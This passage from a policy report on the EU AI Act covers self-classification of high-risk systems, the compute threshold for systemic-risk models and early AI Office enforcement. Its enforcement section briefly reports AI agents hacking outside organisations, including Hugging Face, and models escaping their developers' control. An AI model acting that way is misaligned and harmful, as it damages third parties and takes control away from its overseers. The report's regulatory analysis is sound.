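The Act relies on companies to classify their systems correctly. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems. The researchers, who all work at Siemens, built an online tool that leads users through the Act's rules question by question. They first watched 11 people classify an AI system from their own work. Another 67 people then used the tool on their own.

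Users in the first phase had trouble with basic terms, and some could not tell whether their product counted as an "AI system". The term "safety component" was particularly difficult because other EU laws define it differently, so an engineer who knew one of those laws could misclassify a system without noticing. Several users misclassified systems because they answered questions about prohibited uses based on how someone might abuse the system instead of its intended purpose.

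The hardest question was whether any of about 20 product laws required an outside check. Users had to know the scope and procedures of each law to answer it. In the second phase, 21 of the 67 users reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one.

Only half of the ten people who answered a follow-up survey after the first phase felt confident using the tool without help. Users in the second phase rated access to an expert very highly, but only six of the 67 clicked to see the contact details. People may not ask for help when they don't realise they have misunderstood a question.

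Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the 67 results with experts' answers, so nobody knows how many were wrong or whether the mistakes tended to put systems in too low a risk class. All the participants worked for one large company. They also had nothing to gain from a low classification, so the study can show honest confusion but not deliberate misclassification.

Companies do have a financial reason to classify low. The Act sets fines for breaking the high-risk rules at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher figure is the limit, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower, and the Omnibus extended that concession to somewhat larger firms. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €20 million would have to spend €200,000 to meet the duties. Its largest possible fine is 3% of €20 million, or €600,000. If it considers only the fine, claiming the exemption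 falsely pays unless

chance of the maximum fine > 200,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 33%

These numbers are invented, and a real firm would also risk damage to its reputation and an order to withdraw the product, which could cost far more than the fine. The example still shows that the deterrent depends heavily on how often authorities check, and many national authorities were not ready in 2026.

### Closed lists and self-assessment

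Critics of the high-risk class object to its closed list as well as to self-assessment. A system outside the eight areas is not high-risk under Annex III, however much harm it does. The Commission can add new uses within those areas if they are at least as dangerous as the existing ones, but adding a ninth area requires new legislation. Some uses are also hard to classify. Schnitzer and colleagues cite research that found some biometric systems did not fit clearly into any one category.

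Critics of self-assessment point out that the provider controls most of the steps. It defines the system's intended purpose, which largely determines the class. It can claim the exemption for itself, and if it doesn't, it usually assesses its own compliance.

The main defence of a closed list of high-risk systems is legal certainty. A company can read the list before it builds anything, whereas a general rule against "dangerous AI" would leave it unsure what was covered. A closed list also spares the many harmless systems. Europe doesn't have enough inspectors for an outside inspection of every hiring program. Self-assessment is easier to defend when a regulator can demand the provider's reasoning, overrule it and punish a false claim. European regulators will have those powers, but they can't use them on high-risk systems until the rules apply.

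The amended registration rule is harder to defend. A short summary of a provider's reasons takes little work to write, since the provider must document its full assessment anyway. Publishing it would have let journalists and competitors look for weak claims, which would have helped overstretched authorities.

### The compute rule for models

A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes it of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. For ordinary training, a good approximation is

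operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
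| 300 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The first two models are nearly identical but fall on opposite sides of the line, as can happen with any cut-off. A more serious problem is that training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

- Training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. After two such years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the line.
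- Some models use only part of themselves for each token. One with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, needs only about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens.
- A small model can learn from a large model's answers. The formula, applied to the small model, leaves out the computing that went into the large one.
- Models can do better on hard problems by reasoning for longer. That takes computing power when people use the model and adds nothing to the training total.

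Like the high-risk class, the rule also ignores safeguards.

The compute rule's main advantage is that a company can calculate its training compute before training ends and has little room to argue about the figure. Unlike some company thresholds, the rule does not depend on how anyone interprets words such as "meaningful" or "novel". The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk class, for example after an alert from its scientific advisers, and it can change the threshold. The rule is therefore best understood as a first filter, and it will work badly if the Commission never uses those other powers.

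A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold or will cross it. The provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, but it has to persuade the Commission, which makes the decision. For high-risk systems, by contrast, a provider's claim to an exemption takes effect without approval, and an authority has to act to overturn it.

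### What providers of systemic-risk models must do

Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks, which include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

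The class therefore requires providers to reduce risks, but the Act does not specify a filter or a level of security. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework with risk tiers, much like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI already had, and commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Risk tiers, which companies first devised themselves, are now one way to show compliance with the Act. Signing the code does not prove compliance, though, since the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

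The Code also requires a company to assign responsibility for risk internally, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The company must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. An auditor would have to look at actual decisions to learn whether those people can stop a release.

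### Enforcement by the AI Office

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that it planned to rely on alerts from independent scientists during that time. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could begin enforcing the duties. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

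The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict access to a model and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, and his claim of full enforcement is largely right for general-purpose models. It is wrong for high-risk systems, and the Parliament's briefing expects the Act to take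 full effect only in 2028.

The AI Office has started to use its powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its 60-member Scientific Panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

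No fine, restriction or recall had been reported by early December. That is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and requests for information are a normal first step. But the AI Office is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of its staff work on AI safety, and Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The Omnibus gave the office more to do, including sole responsibility for many systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model. It requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify how much.

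The outcome of the two investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the incidents. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an attack on a real company's servers is such testing, whatever the developer intended. The exemption also fits the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol.

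If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap because it does not cover tests that developers run with a model's filters off.
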